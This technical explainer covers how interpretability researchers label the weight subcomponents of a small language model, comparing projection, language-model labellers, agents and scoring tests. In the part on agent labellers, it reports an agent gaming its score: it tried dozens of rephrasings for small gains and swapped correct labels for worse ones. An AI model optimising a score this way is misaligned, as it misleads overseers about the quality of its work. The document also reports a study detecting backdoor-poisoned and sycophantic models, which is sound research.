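We take the dot product of the read direction with each token's input embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the model. The 67-million-parameter model uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding. If the invented model does too, a read direction V = (0, −1, 0.5) has a dot product of 2.5 with "ran", −0.5 with "the" and −1 with both "her" and "his", so it looks like a detector for "ran".

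No single VPD subcomponent allows both projections, because each of the six matrices in a layer touches the residual stream on one side only:

| Matrix | Read direction | Write direction |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key | Residual stream: project onto embeddings | Inside the attention heads: no projection |
| Value | Residual stream: project onto embeddings | Inside the heads: project after multiplying by the output matrix |
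| Attention output | Inside the heads | Residual stream: project onto unembeddings |
| MLP up-projection | Residual stream: project onto embeddings | MLP neurons: a nonlinear function follows |
| MLP down-projection | MLP neurons | Residual stream: project onto unembeddings |

A calculation that ignores this table can still run without an error. The query matrix in the 67-million-parameter model has 768 outputs, which matches the width of the residual stream. Multiplying a query subcomponent's write direction by the unembedding matrix therefore gives scores that can be sorted into a list of tokens, but the list is meaningless because the model never adds that vector to the residual stream.

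Projecting a read direction is most reliable in the first layer, where the residual stream still consists mostly of token embeddings. In later layers, the stream also carries information about context. For example, the third-layer subcomponent that matters on verbs responds much more strongly to "like" as a verb than as a preposition. A projection gives the token "like" one score, so it can't capture that difference. It also can't reveal a component that responds to a token's position rather than the token itself.

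### When later layers intervene

Projecting a write direction captures only the direct path, where the component's contribution reaches the unembedding unchanged. Every later layer also reads the residual stream and may respond to what the component wrote.

Suppose a later component in the invented model reads the first entry of the residual stream and adds −2 times that number to the same entry. The original component wrote (1, 0.5, 0), so the total change after the later component is (−1, 0.5, 0). This adds −1.5 to the logit of "her" and 2.5 to that of "his". The original component now has the opposite effect on the output, even though the projection of its write direction has not changed.

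Attention layers can also carry the signal to another position. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how their model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", using gradients to estimate how much each subcomponent directly influences others and the output. In the first layer, a down-projection subcomponent that is active on female names, among other things, writes to the residual stream at "princess". Value and output subcomponents in the last layer's attention then carry the information to "lost", where it promotes "her". The first subcomponent's contribution to "her" therefore arises one position after "princess" and depends on the last attention layer. A projection of its write direction might well produce a list of female words, but that wouldn't show that the subcomponent makes those words more likely as the next token after "princess".

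A component can affect the output both directly and through later components. When the model has to close an angle bracket, one down-projection subcomponent in the third layer contributes directly to the score of ">" and also feeds up-projection subcomponents in the fourth layer that help produce the same prediction. Projection would identify the right token here but understate the subcomponent's effect.

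Even in the last layer, a token list can fail to show what a subcomponent does. One attention output subcomponent there has strong connections to many others, and the team thinks it mainly sets the typical size of activations. Deleting it ruins the bracket prediction, though it seems to have no particular connection with brackets. Projecting it onto the vocabulary would still produce ten top tokens, but so would projecting a random vector.

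### Queries and keys

Query and key subcomponents affect the output only by changing where the model attends. One can still form a hypothesis about them from the weights, by asking how strongly a given query subcomponent and a given key subcomponent raise attention when both are active. Bushnaq and colleagues measure this with the static interaction strength, calculated for each attention head *h* and each distance τ between the two tokens:

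S = (s_Q |V_Q| U_Qʰ)ᵀ R_τ (s_K |V_K| U_Kʰ)

Here U_Qʰ and U_Kʰ are the parts of the two write directions that belong to head *h*. The lengths |V_Q| and |V_K| put all subcomponents on a common scale. R_τ is the rotation that the model uses to encode distance, as part of its rotary position embedding. s_Q and s_K are the signs, +1 or −1, of each subcomponent's average activation at the tokens where it matters. These signs come from running the model on text, so the measure depends on more than the weights.

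The rotation can make one pair of subcomponents behave differently at different distances. Suppose a head has only two dimensions, the scaled write directions are (2, 0) and (3, 0), and R_τ turns a vector by 30 degrees per token of distance. The interaction strength is then 6 cos(30° × τ), which is 6 at distance 0, about 5.2 at distance 1, 0 at distance 3 and −6 at distance 6. This pair would draw attention to very recent tokens and away from those six tokens back. A real head adds many two-dimensional rotations that turn at different speeds.

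Each head has its own softmax, so raw strengths from different heads are not comparable. The team therefore subtracts each head's mean strength from its raw strengths and divides by that head's standard deviation.

In layer 1 (the second layer), the query subcomponent 1.attn.q:316 and the key subcomponent 1.attn.k:329 are both nearly always active. They interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at longer ones. This pattern holds across several heads and suggests that the pair makes the model attend to recent tokens. At longer distances, the same query subcomponent interacts most strongly with 1.attn.k:119, which matters on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and newlines. That pair seems to direct attention back to the last boundary in the text. The team also used interaction strength to find the two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one for "there", that work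 with the copula subcomponent 1.attn.q:308.

A high interaction strength means only that the two subcomponents would raise attention if both were active at the right distance. To check whether this happens on a given text, the team multiplies the interaction strength by the two subcomponents' actual matches on that text, as in the earlier copula example. Neither calculation shows which tokens become more likely, because that depends on what the value and output matrices move once the model attends. A label based on interaction strength should therefore describe where attention goes, for example "from copula verbs back to *it*".

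### Word lists for neurons, heads and singular vectors

Researchers projected weights onto the vocabulary well before VPD. Dar, Geva and colleagues (*Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, 2022) extended the technique to all the main weight matrices of a transformer, working mostly with GPT-2. Earlier work had covered the vectors that MLP neurons write, and they added the vectors that neurons read and the attention matrices. For each head, they multiplied the query and key matrices and projected both sides onto the vocabulary, which gave a score for every pair of tokens. With about 50,000 tokens, that makes about 2.5 billion scores per head, so a person can look only at the largest.

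Because they needed short lists, they use plain dot products between a read direction and the embeddings. An exact translation into token coordinates would use an inverse of the embedding matrix, but the top entries of the resulting list represented the vector poorly. Dot products preserve more of the vector in a short list.

To test the framework, Dar and colleagues took a model trained to judge film reviews and used the vocabulary to translate its weights into those of another model without that training. In 30% of cases, the combined model classified reviews with 70% accuracy (guessing would give about 50%). They also projected the changes that such training made to GPT-2's weights and found words that express opinions of films. These results are evidence that the vocabulary is a meaningful set of coordinates for weights. They don't establish that the word list for any one neuron or head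 describes its effect, since neither test removes or alters an individual neuron or head. Elhelo and Geva (2024) later used projection to label whole attention heads.

In 2022, Beren Millidge and Sid Black computed the singular value decomposition of MLP matrices and of each head's combined value and output matrix in GPT-2 models, then projected the singular vectors onto the vocabulary. Many of the token lists had a clear common theme, and the researchers used a language model to name the themes. The read and write directions of a combined value-output matrix both lie in the residual stream, so a singular component of this matrix, unlike a VPD subcomponent, can have a token list for each direction.

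Millidge and Black also deleted individual singular directions from the weights and found that the logits of tokens related to the theme changed much more than those of unrelated tokens. This is direct evidence for the claim about output, at least for the directions they tried. In the discussion of their post, they defended starting with the relatively easy information that linear methods can uncover, while accepting that MLPs and attention compute their outputs nonlinearly.

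Singular vectors have a weakness as units for labelling. When two singular values are equal, the decomposition isn't unique, because

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ

If u₁ writes colours and u₂ writes cities, the right-hand side describes the same matrix with two pieces that each write a mixture of both. Nothing in the matrix favours either version. When the values are close but not equal, a small change in the weights can turn one version into something near the other.

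Later work has nevertheless found structure along singular directions. *Beyond Components* uses them to separate several independent computations within a single head or MLP and checks the results on standard tasks, such as predicting which of two named people a sentence should mention next. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* reports interpretable rank-one pieces in MLP matrices and recommends the approach because it needs no training.

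A low singular value is a poor reason to leave a direction unlabelled. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compared the singular values of matrices in BERT, Pythia and a Llama model with those expected of random matrices. Some kinds of matrix differed substantially from random ones, while others had stayed close to their random starting point. The differences appeared among both the smallest and the largest singular values, and the corresponding singular vectors overlapped with the main directions in the model's activations. Where a matrix looks random, a neat word list may not reflect anything learned in training, because the annotators in the BERT study readily found patterns along random directions.

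### What the model predicts where the component fires

The automatic labels for VPD subcomponents use a different kind of output evidence, tables of the tokens that the model predicts where a subcomponent fires. These tables come from complete runs of the model, so they include the effects of all later layers, and they are available for every type of matrix.

They are correlations, however, and may arise because the subcomponent and the prediction both depend on the same earlier words. For example, a subcomponent might fire on "Thank" and lower the probability of "you" from 97% to 95%. At every firing, "you" would still be by far the most likely next token, so it would top both tables, and a labeller could easily write "predicts *you* after *Thank*" even though the subcomponent makes "you" less likely. Projecting its write direction would place "you" among the lowered tokens, provided that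 the subcomponent acts through the direct path.

The problem is worse for key subcomponents, which mostly take effect when later tokens attend back to them. The table for 1.attn.k:485 would probably include "is" and "are" even if the subcomponent contributed nothing to predicting them, because those words often follow "there".

The two kinds of evidence fail for different reasons, so it is useful to compare them. If a last-layer down-projection subcomponent fires where the model predicts closing brackets and its write direction also points towards closing brackets, the label "raises closing brackets" has good support even before ablation. If the two point to different tokens, the component may be suppressing a prediction, working through later layers or only firing alongside the components responsible. Bushnaq and colleagues did not list projections among the evidence for their labeller.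 In the "princess" example, they noticed that a third-layer down-projection subcomponent matters when the model is about to predict an object pronoun, a role its automatic label had missed. The subcomponent was one of the two largest direct contributors to "her", so a projection might have helped the labeller find this role.

### Language models that read raw weights

Projection needs a person or program to choose which matrices to multiply. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, the weights of other networks and asked it what those networks did. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Astra identified the game that a small network played, the shape that an image generator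 drew and the language on which a tiny transformer was trained. It could not identify from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its users), but it could after inspecting their attention patterns.

The MIT team knew the right answers, so they could check Astra's. As a control, they shuffled the weights, which destroys the structure but keeps the same numbers. The experiments gave Astra different resources, ranging from raw weights alone to code and limited feedback on behaviour (*WeightBench*, 2026).

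Two results come close to labelling a component. In small character-level language models, Astra found the attention heads that copy earlier text by multiplying their weight matrices together, a method interpretability researchers published in 2021. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it hit the length limit, Astra identified a direction, written by the MLPs of layers 15 and 19, that promoted the repetition. *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that after Astra weakened the direction by changing 131,072 weights, the share of maths answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33.1%, and the model's MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. A similar attempt on a model that seldom repeated itself raised its score only from 6.8% to 7.7%, which is consistent with the edit removing loops rather than adding mathematical ability.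 But Astra could run code and up to 50 rounds of trials on the Qwen model, so it may have found the edit partly by search, and the result doesn't show that it understood the direction from the weights.

Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the main experiments within days, in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026). Astra named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts and the right shape in 9 of 9, and its accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights. This showed that Astra was using the weights, but the team concluded that it was mostly using the input layer. The game networks take a 10 × 10 grid with separate channels for the player, moving objects, rewards and obstacles, so each first-layer weight corresponds to a known square and kind of object. A person can see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze in a simple heatmap of those weights.

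This is much like projecting a read direction onto token embeddings. The weights are readable because they connect to inputs that already have names. To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. For Whac-A-Mole, it found the nine holes and named the game in all three attempts, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, when a separate action whacks them. For a game in which an asteroid falls towards a spaceship, it described the movement accurately but missed that the ship fires the bullets. It worked out an unusual rule in only one of nine attempts, identifying that "up" and "down" fire shots in the third game, and it gave that reading a confidence of 64%.

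Astra did much better at translating a Breakout network into a Python program. The program chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But the network was far tidier than one that learns by training, because another instance of Astra had written its weights by hand and only 815 of the 20,486 were nonzero.

Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to identify which of two 190-million-parameter language models had been poisoned, without running any code. The poisoned model had learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs when the poison was mixed in throughout training. When the poison came only at the end, it chose correctly in 7 of 10, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time.

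Astra's explanations were wrong even when its choice was right. For the model poisoned throughout, Astra noticed that some rare tokens had trained embeddings in one model and apparently untrained ones in the other, and it took those tokens for the trigger. They more likely came from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. For the model poisoned at the end, Astra usually pointed to the output weights of the end-of-text token and inferred that the model had learned to stop early.

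## Writing the label with a language model

To label each subcomponent, Bushnaq and colleagues sent the evidence in a single prompt to a preview version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its reasoning effort set to medium. Gemini could not run the 67-million-parameter model, request more passages or revise a label after a test. Only 9,972 subcomponents are alive, so at least 28 of the 10,000 labels describe subcomponents that the model almost never needs.

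### What the prompt contains

Each prompt had seven parts:

1. A short description of VPD.
2. An explanation of how causal importance differs from subcomponent activation, with an instruction to give most weight to importance and to treat tokens with high activation but low importance as background.
3. A note that the overall sign of the activation is arbitrary, but that positive and negative examples may correspond to two different roles.
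4. The subcomponent's location, such as "MLP up-projection in the 2nd of 4 blocks", and its firing density.
5. The tables of input tokens and predicted tokens, ranked by recall and by PMI.
6. The sample of up to 30 passages, with the importance and activation printed beside each firing token.
7. The task, which was to return an eight-word label and a short summary of the reasoning.

The location is useful because the same firing pattern can mean different things in different matrices. A query subcomponent that fires on "is" affects where the model attends from that word, while a last-layer down-projection subcomponent with the same firing pattern directly changes the next-token scores. The firing density limits how broad the label can plausibly be. "Punctuation" may suit a subcomponent that fires on 16% of tokens, but one that fires once in 100,000 tokens must depend on something much rarer.

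Some passages contain counterexamples to a wrong label. For the verb subcomponent described earlier, the passage "I'd like to do something like this" would have numbers beside the first "like" and "do" but not beside the second "like". A careful labeller could tell from this passage alone that the subcomponent matters on verbs, not on the word "like" in general.

The instruction about background tokens probably has little effect, because the prompt includes numbers only for firing tokens. If "the challenge is enormous" appeared in a passage for 1.attn.q:308, the prompt would not show Gemini the verb's high activation.

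### One component from evidence to label

The prompt for 1.attn.q:308 would have described it as a query subcomponent in the second of four blocks. Its passages include phrases such as "there was a risk", "There is a theorem" and "it was announced", with numbers beside the verbs. The same few verbs presumably topped the input-token tables. Gemini's label, which Goodfire prints in the web version of the paper, was "fires on existence and state verbs (is, was, there are/is)".

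| Phrase | Does the label cover the verb? | Does the subcomponent matter there? |
|---|---|---|
| there was a risk | Yes | Yes |
| it was announced | Yes | Yes |
| the challenge is enormous | Yes | No |
| he was excited | Yes | Usually not after a personal pronoun |

The label includes the right verbs but leaves out the condition that "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier. The words "there are/is" in the brackets suggest that Gemini detected some of this context, but it listed them as another example, not as a requirement. The word "it" doesn't appear in the label.

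The prompt probably contained the evidence for the condition, since a 41-token window often includes a second "is" or "was" with no numbers beside it. But "it" and "there" are so common that finding them in most of the passages would not seem remarkable. The researchers' one-line summary of the subcomponent is about as broad as Gemini's. They found the condition only after looking at passages with high activation but low importance.

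### Labels that the researchers found to be wrong

Bushnaq and colleagues mention four faulty labels, which they noticed while studying particular subcomponents by hand. They don't explain what went wrong, so the causes suggested here are inferred from the prompt's contents.

Two of the four belong to 1.attn.q:149 and 1.attn.q:497, the query subcomponents that tend to activate just after the first token of a passage. The prompt doesn't include positions, and when the firings fall on the second or third token, the windows look much like ordinary excerpts that start mid-sentence. The token tables don't help, because almost any token can come second. A count of firings by position would probably have revealed the pattern.

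The third label, for 2.mlp.down:773, left out the link with object pronouns, although the tables of predicted tokens contained evidence of it. The subcomponent's strongest input in the "princess" example comes from a subcomponent that detects verbs. Many kinds of word follow verbs, so the pronouns may have been hard to spot among the articles and prepositions. The subcomponent also matters in other situations, which the label's eight words would have had to cover too.

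The fourth label, for 3.attn.v:120, evidently limited the subcomponent to mathematical notation in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The team saw that it sometimes activates slightly on other tokens, including "Appendix", "proof" and "Newton", in the kind of text that often contains LaTeX. A random sample of 30 firings could easily have included none of these. Or the causal importance on such tokens may stay below the 0.1 threshold, so they never count as firings. The label would then be correct about when the subcomponent matters, but too narrow as a description of what it responds to.

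Gemini also assigned output roles that the evidence could not support. It labelled 1.attn.k:485 "predicts existence or copula verbs after 'there' / 'it'", although nobody has established that this key subcomponent makes those verbs more likely. Of the 24 labels Goodfire prints in its discussion of how layer 1 handles punctuation and linking verbs, six use some form of the word "predict". All six describe key or value subcomponents, which can affect a prediction only through attention. The tables of predicted tokens therefore seem to have led Gemini to assign output roles without good evidence, while it missed the role of 2.mlp.down:773.

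The four faulty labels came up by chance, so they can't be used to estimate how often labels are wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues don't describe a score for the labels. Their intruder detection test checks whether a subcomponent's passages resemble one another, and it doesn't use the label, so a wrong label would not lower the result.

There is a rough error rate for a similar method. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a project for the autumn 2025 round of the SPAR research programme, checked labels for units of a sparse autoencoder trained on Google's small Gemma 2 model. The labels came from Delphi, a widely used open-source library that shows a language model passages on which a unit is active and asks for the pattern. Of the first 50 labels, 19 failed at least one of the researchers' criteria:

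- Seven were too broad or too narrow.
- Seven described input patterns for units that were better described by their effect on the output.
- Three were unclear or too long.
- Two were factually wrong.

The 38% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 50 labels, and it may not carry over to VPD. The labeller was Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Delphi doesn't show it which tokens a unit promotes. But the first two kinds of failure also appear in the VPD labels.

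### Short labels and multiple roles

Eight words are plenty for a subcomponent like 1.attn.v:299, which "fires on commas and semicolons". They are less adequate when a layer contains many related subcomponents. These six labels all belong to value subcomponents in layer 1:

- 1.attn.v:22: "punctuation, syntax, and formatting tokens"
- 1.attn.v:188: "structural punctuation and syntax symbols"
- 1.attn.v:195: "fires on delimiters and structural punctuation"
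- 1.attn.v:389: "delimiters and punctuation in structured text and code"
- 1.attn.v:984: "fires on punctuation and symbols"
- 1.attn.v:1000: "fires on punctuation, delimiters, and structural boundaries"

The six subcomponents should be somewhat similar, because Goodfire lists them together as tending to matter on the same tokens as a key subcomponent for punctuation. But VPD kept them separate, and a reader can't tell from the labels how they differ. They may matter on different punctuation marks, or they may write different information about the same marks. Gemini was shown each subcomponent alone, so it couldn't compare them. One could show a labeller all six sets of passages together and ask how they differ.

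Longer labels have their own problems. One Delphi label in the review by Parkhamchuk and Payne used 89 words to list markers for days of the week and ranges of time, when the pattern was just information about time in formal event announcements. Extra detail can also lower a label's score. The label "the phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on a test of whether a language model could use it to predict which texts activate the unit. A person's label for the same unit, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think qualifications confuse the model that applies the label. If so, short labels score higher partly because of that model's limits, and they are not necessarily more accurate.

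How much this matters depends on what the label is for. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, treats its short labels as aids to reading its results, not as definitive names. Eight words are enough for someone searching 10,000 subcomponents for those related to brackets, but someone who plans to edit one of them needs to know the exceptions to its label.

A single short label also works poorly when a component has several roles. For example, 0.mlp.down:3473 matters on female names and other text about women, but also in other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones. A label that mentions only women would fit the "princess" example but mislead elsewhere, while a label broad enough to cover every context would give almost no information. VPD's prompt includes a warning that a subcomponent may have two roles, but the labeller must still give one label. If the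 roles have opposite signs, the simplest fix would be to split the passages by sign and label each group separately. If the roles have the same sign, the labeller would have to sort the passages itself. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps several interpretations when a unit has several meanings.

The VPD task, as Bushnaq and colleagues describe it, also lacks an option to report that there is no clear pattern. They themselves could not tell which closing delimiter subcomponent 1.attn.o:362 relates to, though it fires on short stretches of text as if one were still to come. A labeller that must always answer will write a label for such a subcomponent anyway, and may word it as confidently as any other.

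### Non-firing examples and evidence about output

Passages on which a component does not fire are useful only if it comes close to firing on them. For example, "the challenge is enormous" would help find the limits of 1.attn.q:308, whereas a random sentence about football would not. With VPD, such passages are easy to collect by looking for tokens with high activation and an importance near zero. Adding thirty of them would roughly double the length of the example section and give Gemini the comparison that the researchers used.

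A labeller can also write its own near-misses. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave a language model tools to do this. In one case, the model's first hypothesis was that a unit responded to the word "video". It then wrote sentences about music videos, which did not activate the unit, and its final hypothesis was that the unit responded to recorded evidence. The same method could work for weight components, but VPD trained its importance network on ordinary text, so the network's estimates may be less reliable on short artificial sentences. Checking surprising results by ablation would be safer.

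Output evidence is harder to choose. An output-centric description states which tokens a unit makes more or less likely, whereas an input-centric one states where the unit is active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already described units that output-centric descriptions fit better, and Parkhamchuk and Payne estimated that these made up about 15% of the units they examined. One such unit predicts that the next token will relate to applications, but Delphi described its inputs instead. To recognise such a unit, a labeller needs to see which tokens the unit promotes as well as which tokens tend to follow its activations.

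Projecting the write direction provides that evidence for only some types of matrix. A more general option is to delete the subcomponent in each of its sample passages and list the tokens whose probability changes most. For 10,000 subcomponents with 30 passages each, this takes about 300,000 short runs of a small model, which one modern graphics processor could finish in minutes. The list should cover predictions made at later tokens as well as at the token where the subcomponent fires, because a key subcomponent acts when later tokens attend back to that token. Such a list would have shown Gemini whether 1.attn.k:485 affects the prediction of "is" after "there".

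Even with output evidence, a label may mix claims about a unit's inputs with claims about its effect on the output. *From Input to Output* (2026) addresses this by recording three hypotheses for each sparse autoencoder unit, covering the inputs that activate it, its effect on the output and its overall function. Its system, DAFI, can revise each hypothesis separately. For a VPD subcomponent, it would make sense to add a line on when the component is needed, since 1.attn.q:308 responds to many more verbs than it is needed for.

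### One pass or an agent that runs tests

DAFI and Parkhamchuk and Payne's system are agents, meaning language models that use tools over many steps. An agent proposes a label, tests it on new text or by changing the unit's activation, and revises the label based on the result. This seems well suited to the faulty VPD labels. An agent that could place the same sentence at different points in a passage might have found that 1.attn.q:149 depends on position.

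Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their agent's labels for 27 units with one-pass labels and human labels. The agent could inspect strong and weak activations, write examples that should or should not activate the unit, write pairs of sentences with one difference, and amplify a unit to see how the model's text changed. The human labels came from interpretability researchers who could also test prompts and amplify units.

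| Labeller | Average score | Units on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi, one pass | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human researchers | 67.6% | 1 |

The average combines three automatic scores, which are higher when a label helps a model identify the texts or tokens that activate the unit. By this measure, the agent's extra work did not improve the labels. But the scores may be a poor measure of label quality. The researchers wrote their labels to cover edge cases and output effects, both of which lower the scores. Their label for the unit that anticipates words about applications scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the unit's inputs scored 85.5%.

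The agent also adapted to the scores. It seldom used the tool for amplifying units, because evidence about output did not improve its results. On one unit, it tried 45 rephrasings to gain two points without investigating any further. It sometimes found a correct label and then replaced it with a worse one. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. An agent that revises its labels to raise a score will therefore probably miss whatever the score doesn't measure.

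The agent did do better on some of Delphi's failures. For example, Delphi had attributed one unit to the preposition "on", while the agent correctly identified nouns related to television. Part of the agent's weakness may also come from Claude Haiku 4.5, which powered both methods. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* reports that weaker models may fail to improve their hypotheses, while more capable ones produce sharper conditions. The paper also applies its system to the neurons of a weight-sparse transformer, where the system found neurons that researchers had previously identified by hand. This is encouraging for work on sparse models, but confirming a match with known neurons is easier than judging a label for a neuron nobody has studied.

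The two methods also differ in cost. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, estimated that one-pass labels for 1.5 million GPT-2 units would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is less than a cent each. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per unit, or $3,900 to $17,000 for 10,000 units. Using the agent is affordable for one small model but much less so for a model with millions of components. A sensible compromise would be to label everything in one pass and use an agent only for components that someone intends to edit or rely on.

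### Words or a program

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write their labels for single weights as short programs, which they test by conditional ablation. A program takes a text and a position and returns whether the component should matter there. One for 1.attn.q:308 might look like this:

```
VERBS = {"is", "are", "was", "were", "seems", "exists"}
SUBJECTS = {"it", "there", "here"}

def matters(tokens, i):
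    earlier = tokens[max(0, i - 10):i]
    return tokens[i] in VERBS and any(t in SUBJECTS for t in earlier)
```

Whoever writes the program must settle details that the phrase "existence and state verbs" leaves open, such as whether to list "remains" and how far back to look for an "it". The limit of ten tokens here is a guess, and it is probably too low, since the subcomponent can react to an "it" in an earlier sentence. But anyone can run the program on new text, count its mistakes and change the limit. To test the phrase, a person or a language model must first decide which tokens it covers, and two judges may disagree.

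Programs work best when the condition depends on particular tokens. A program can easily check for "import" or "from", but 1.attn.v:178 matters on words related to position in time, including "December", "2002" and "long". It also matters, to a lesser extent, on words about space, such as "South". A program would need a long list of such words and would still miss some, while a reader can apply the phrase "words about position in time" to words that never appeared in the evidence. A program for the verb subcomponent that distinguishes two uses of "like" would need a grammatical parser. The program could call a language model for such judgements, but this would bring back the ambiguity of free text.

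A program can also fit its evidence too closely. A rule that lists every firing token in the 30 passages would cover all of those firings but might miss most others, so it needs testing on held-out text. Existing studies don't show which format is better, because they label different units in different kinds of model. A labeller could combine the formats, writing a phrase for people to read and a program for tests. A successful test of the program would support the phrase only if both pick out the same tokens, so the labeller would have to check that they do.

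## Scoring coherence and predicting where a component fires

A short label can be accurate only if a component's firings have something in common. Intruder detection measures whether they do, without using a label. A judge language model reads five passages, four on which the component fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing is 20% accurate. If the judge recognises the pattern in a share *p* of the trials and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/5, so a score of 60% means it recognised the pattern in half of them.

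### Subcomponents and transcoder units

Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection to compare VPD subcomponents with transcoder units. They counted a VPD subcomponent as active based on its causal importance, not its activation. They also chose intruders with an activation density similar to that of the real examples, presumably to stop the judge from spotting an intruder by a superficial difference such as the number of active tokens.

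The comparison included per-layer transcoders, whose units each help imitate one MLP layer, and cross-layer transcoders, whose units can write to several layers. The team trained some of each kind layer by layer to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs, and others end to end to reproduce the model's final predictions.

VPD's coherence score depended heavily on the threshold below which causal importances were ignored. Setting it to 0.1 raised the score sharply, with almost no loss in reconstruction. At that threshold, VPD's subcomponents were about as coherent as the units of transcoders trained layer by layer, and more coherent than those of transcoders trained end to end. The end-to-end transcoders are closer to VPD in training objective, because VPD also trains on the model's final output. But transcoders are usually trained layer by layer, so someone choosing between VPD and an ordinary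 transcoder has no reason to expect more coherent units from VPD.

Applying a threshold only to VPD is reasonable because the transcoders' weakest activations are already removed before the test begins. The transcoders use a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. VPD's network for estimating causal importance has no such cutoff.

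A subcomponent can score high and still have a second role. Suppose it fires on verbs half the time and on dates the other half, and a perfect judge sees four random passages where it fires plus an intruder whose active token is a comma. In one trial in eight, all four firings are of the same kind and the intruder is obvious. In three trials in eight, there are two verbs and two dates, and the intruder is still the only passage of its kind. In the other half of the trials, the split is three to one, so two passages look odd and the judge has to guess between them. The judge's accuracy would be 75%, far above chance. If the second role made up only 5% of firings, accuracy would be about 91%.

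The choice of intruder also affects the score. Subcomponent 1.attn.q:308 responds to linking verbs after "it", "there" or "here". Among its passages, an intruder about a comma would be easy to spot, but "the challenge is enormous" would be hard. Matching activation density doesn't control for this difference.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

To test a label, researchers give it to the judge and measure how well the judge predicts where the component fires in held-out text. If they reused the passages from which the label was written, a label that merely listed those passages would score well.

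Simulation is the oldest of these tests. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 models. They then gave GPT-4 each label and some text, and asked it to predict how active the neuron would be at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 when they lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

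When a unit is silent on nearly all tokens, its correlation score depends mostly on predicting where it fires, not how strongly. For example, if the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 4, a prediction of 0, 0, 6, 0 and 6 picks the right tokens but gets both strengths wrong, and the correlation is still 0.92. For this reason, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier. They add that simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a few of the most strongly activating passages mixed with random ones, which gives too much weight to the strongest activations.

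Paulo and colleagues, the EleutherAI team behind the Delphi labelling library, propose two cheaper tests:

- In detection, the judge reads the label and several passages, and decides for each passage whether the unit fires anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether the marks are on the tokens where the unit fires.

A label can score well on one test and badly on the other. Suppose the label for 1.attn.q:308 were "linking verbs", and such verbs made up 2% of all tokens. About 48% of 32-token passages would then contain at least one. In detection, a judge who followed the label would accept every passage where the component fires but also nearly half of the others, for an accuracy of about 76% on a test with equal numbers of each. In fuzzing, with the wrong marks placed on random tokens, the judge would reject 98% of them, for an accuracy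 of 99%. The detection score would be lower because the label names the right tokens but leaves out the context they need. For a component that fires on full stops in legal documents, the label "legal documents" would score well in detection and poorly in fuzzing.

Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that don't need a yes-or-no answer. For the first, a language model calculates how probable a passage is when given the label and when given a fixed dummy label. A good label should raise the probability of passages where the unit fires more than that of other passages. This score agreed least with the other scores. For the second, a model turns labels and passages into vectors and compares them, as a search engine matches queries with documents. This is the fastest test if the model is small enough, which makes it practical to check many more passages per unit.

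All of these tests underrate a unit that is easier to describe by its effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate it. In Google's Gemma 2 model, Paulo and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder unit that makes the model write words associated with reputation. Its inputs have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. A score can also be low because the judge misreads a careful label, as Parkhamchuk and Payne suspected when longer labels scored worse than short ones.

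### Using causal importance as the target

Researchers designed these tests for neurons and sparse autoencoder units. A sparse autoencoder unit's activation is exactly zero on most tokens, but a subcomponent's activation is a dot product, which is hardly ever exactly zero, so a tester has to choose what counts as firing. The tester can count a subcomponent as firing when its causal importance exceeds a threshold, but this also changes the tests.

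In simulation, the judge would predict a number from 0 to 1 at each token. Many firings are at or near 1, so the task is close to a yes-or-no question. The number also leaves out the activation's sign. If a label describes one role for positive activations and another for negative ones, the judge should predict the signed activation too. Otherwise, a label with the two roles swapped would score as well as the correct one.

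The judge also needs to see the text after a token, because causal importance can depend on it. If the passage stops at "there", the judge can't reliably predict whether the key subcomponent 1.attn.k:485 matters on that word, however good the label is. The judge needs enough earlier text too, because the "it" relevant to 1.attn.q:308 may be in a previous sentence.

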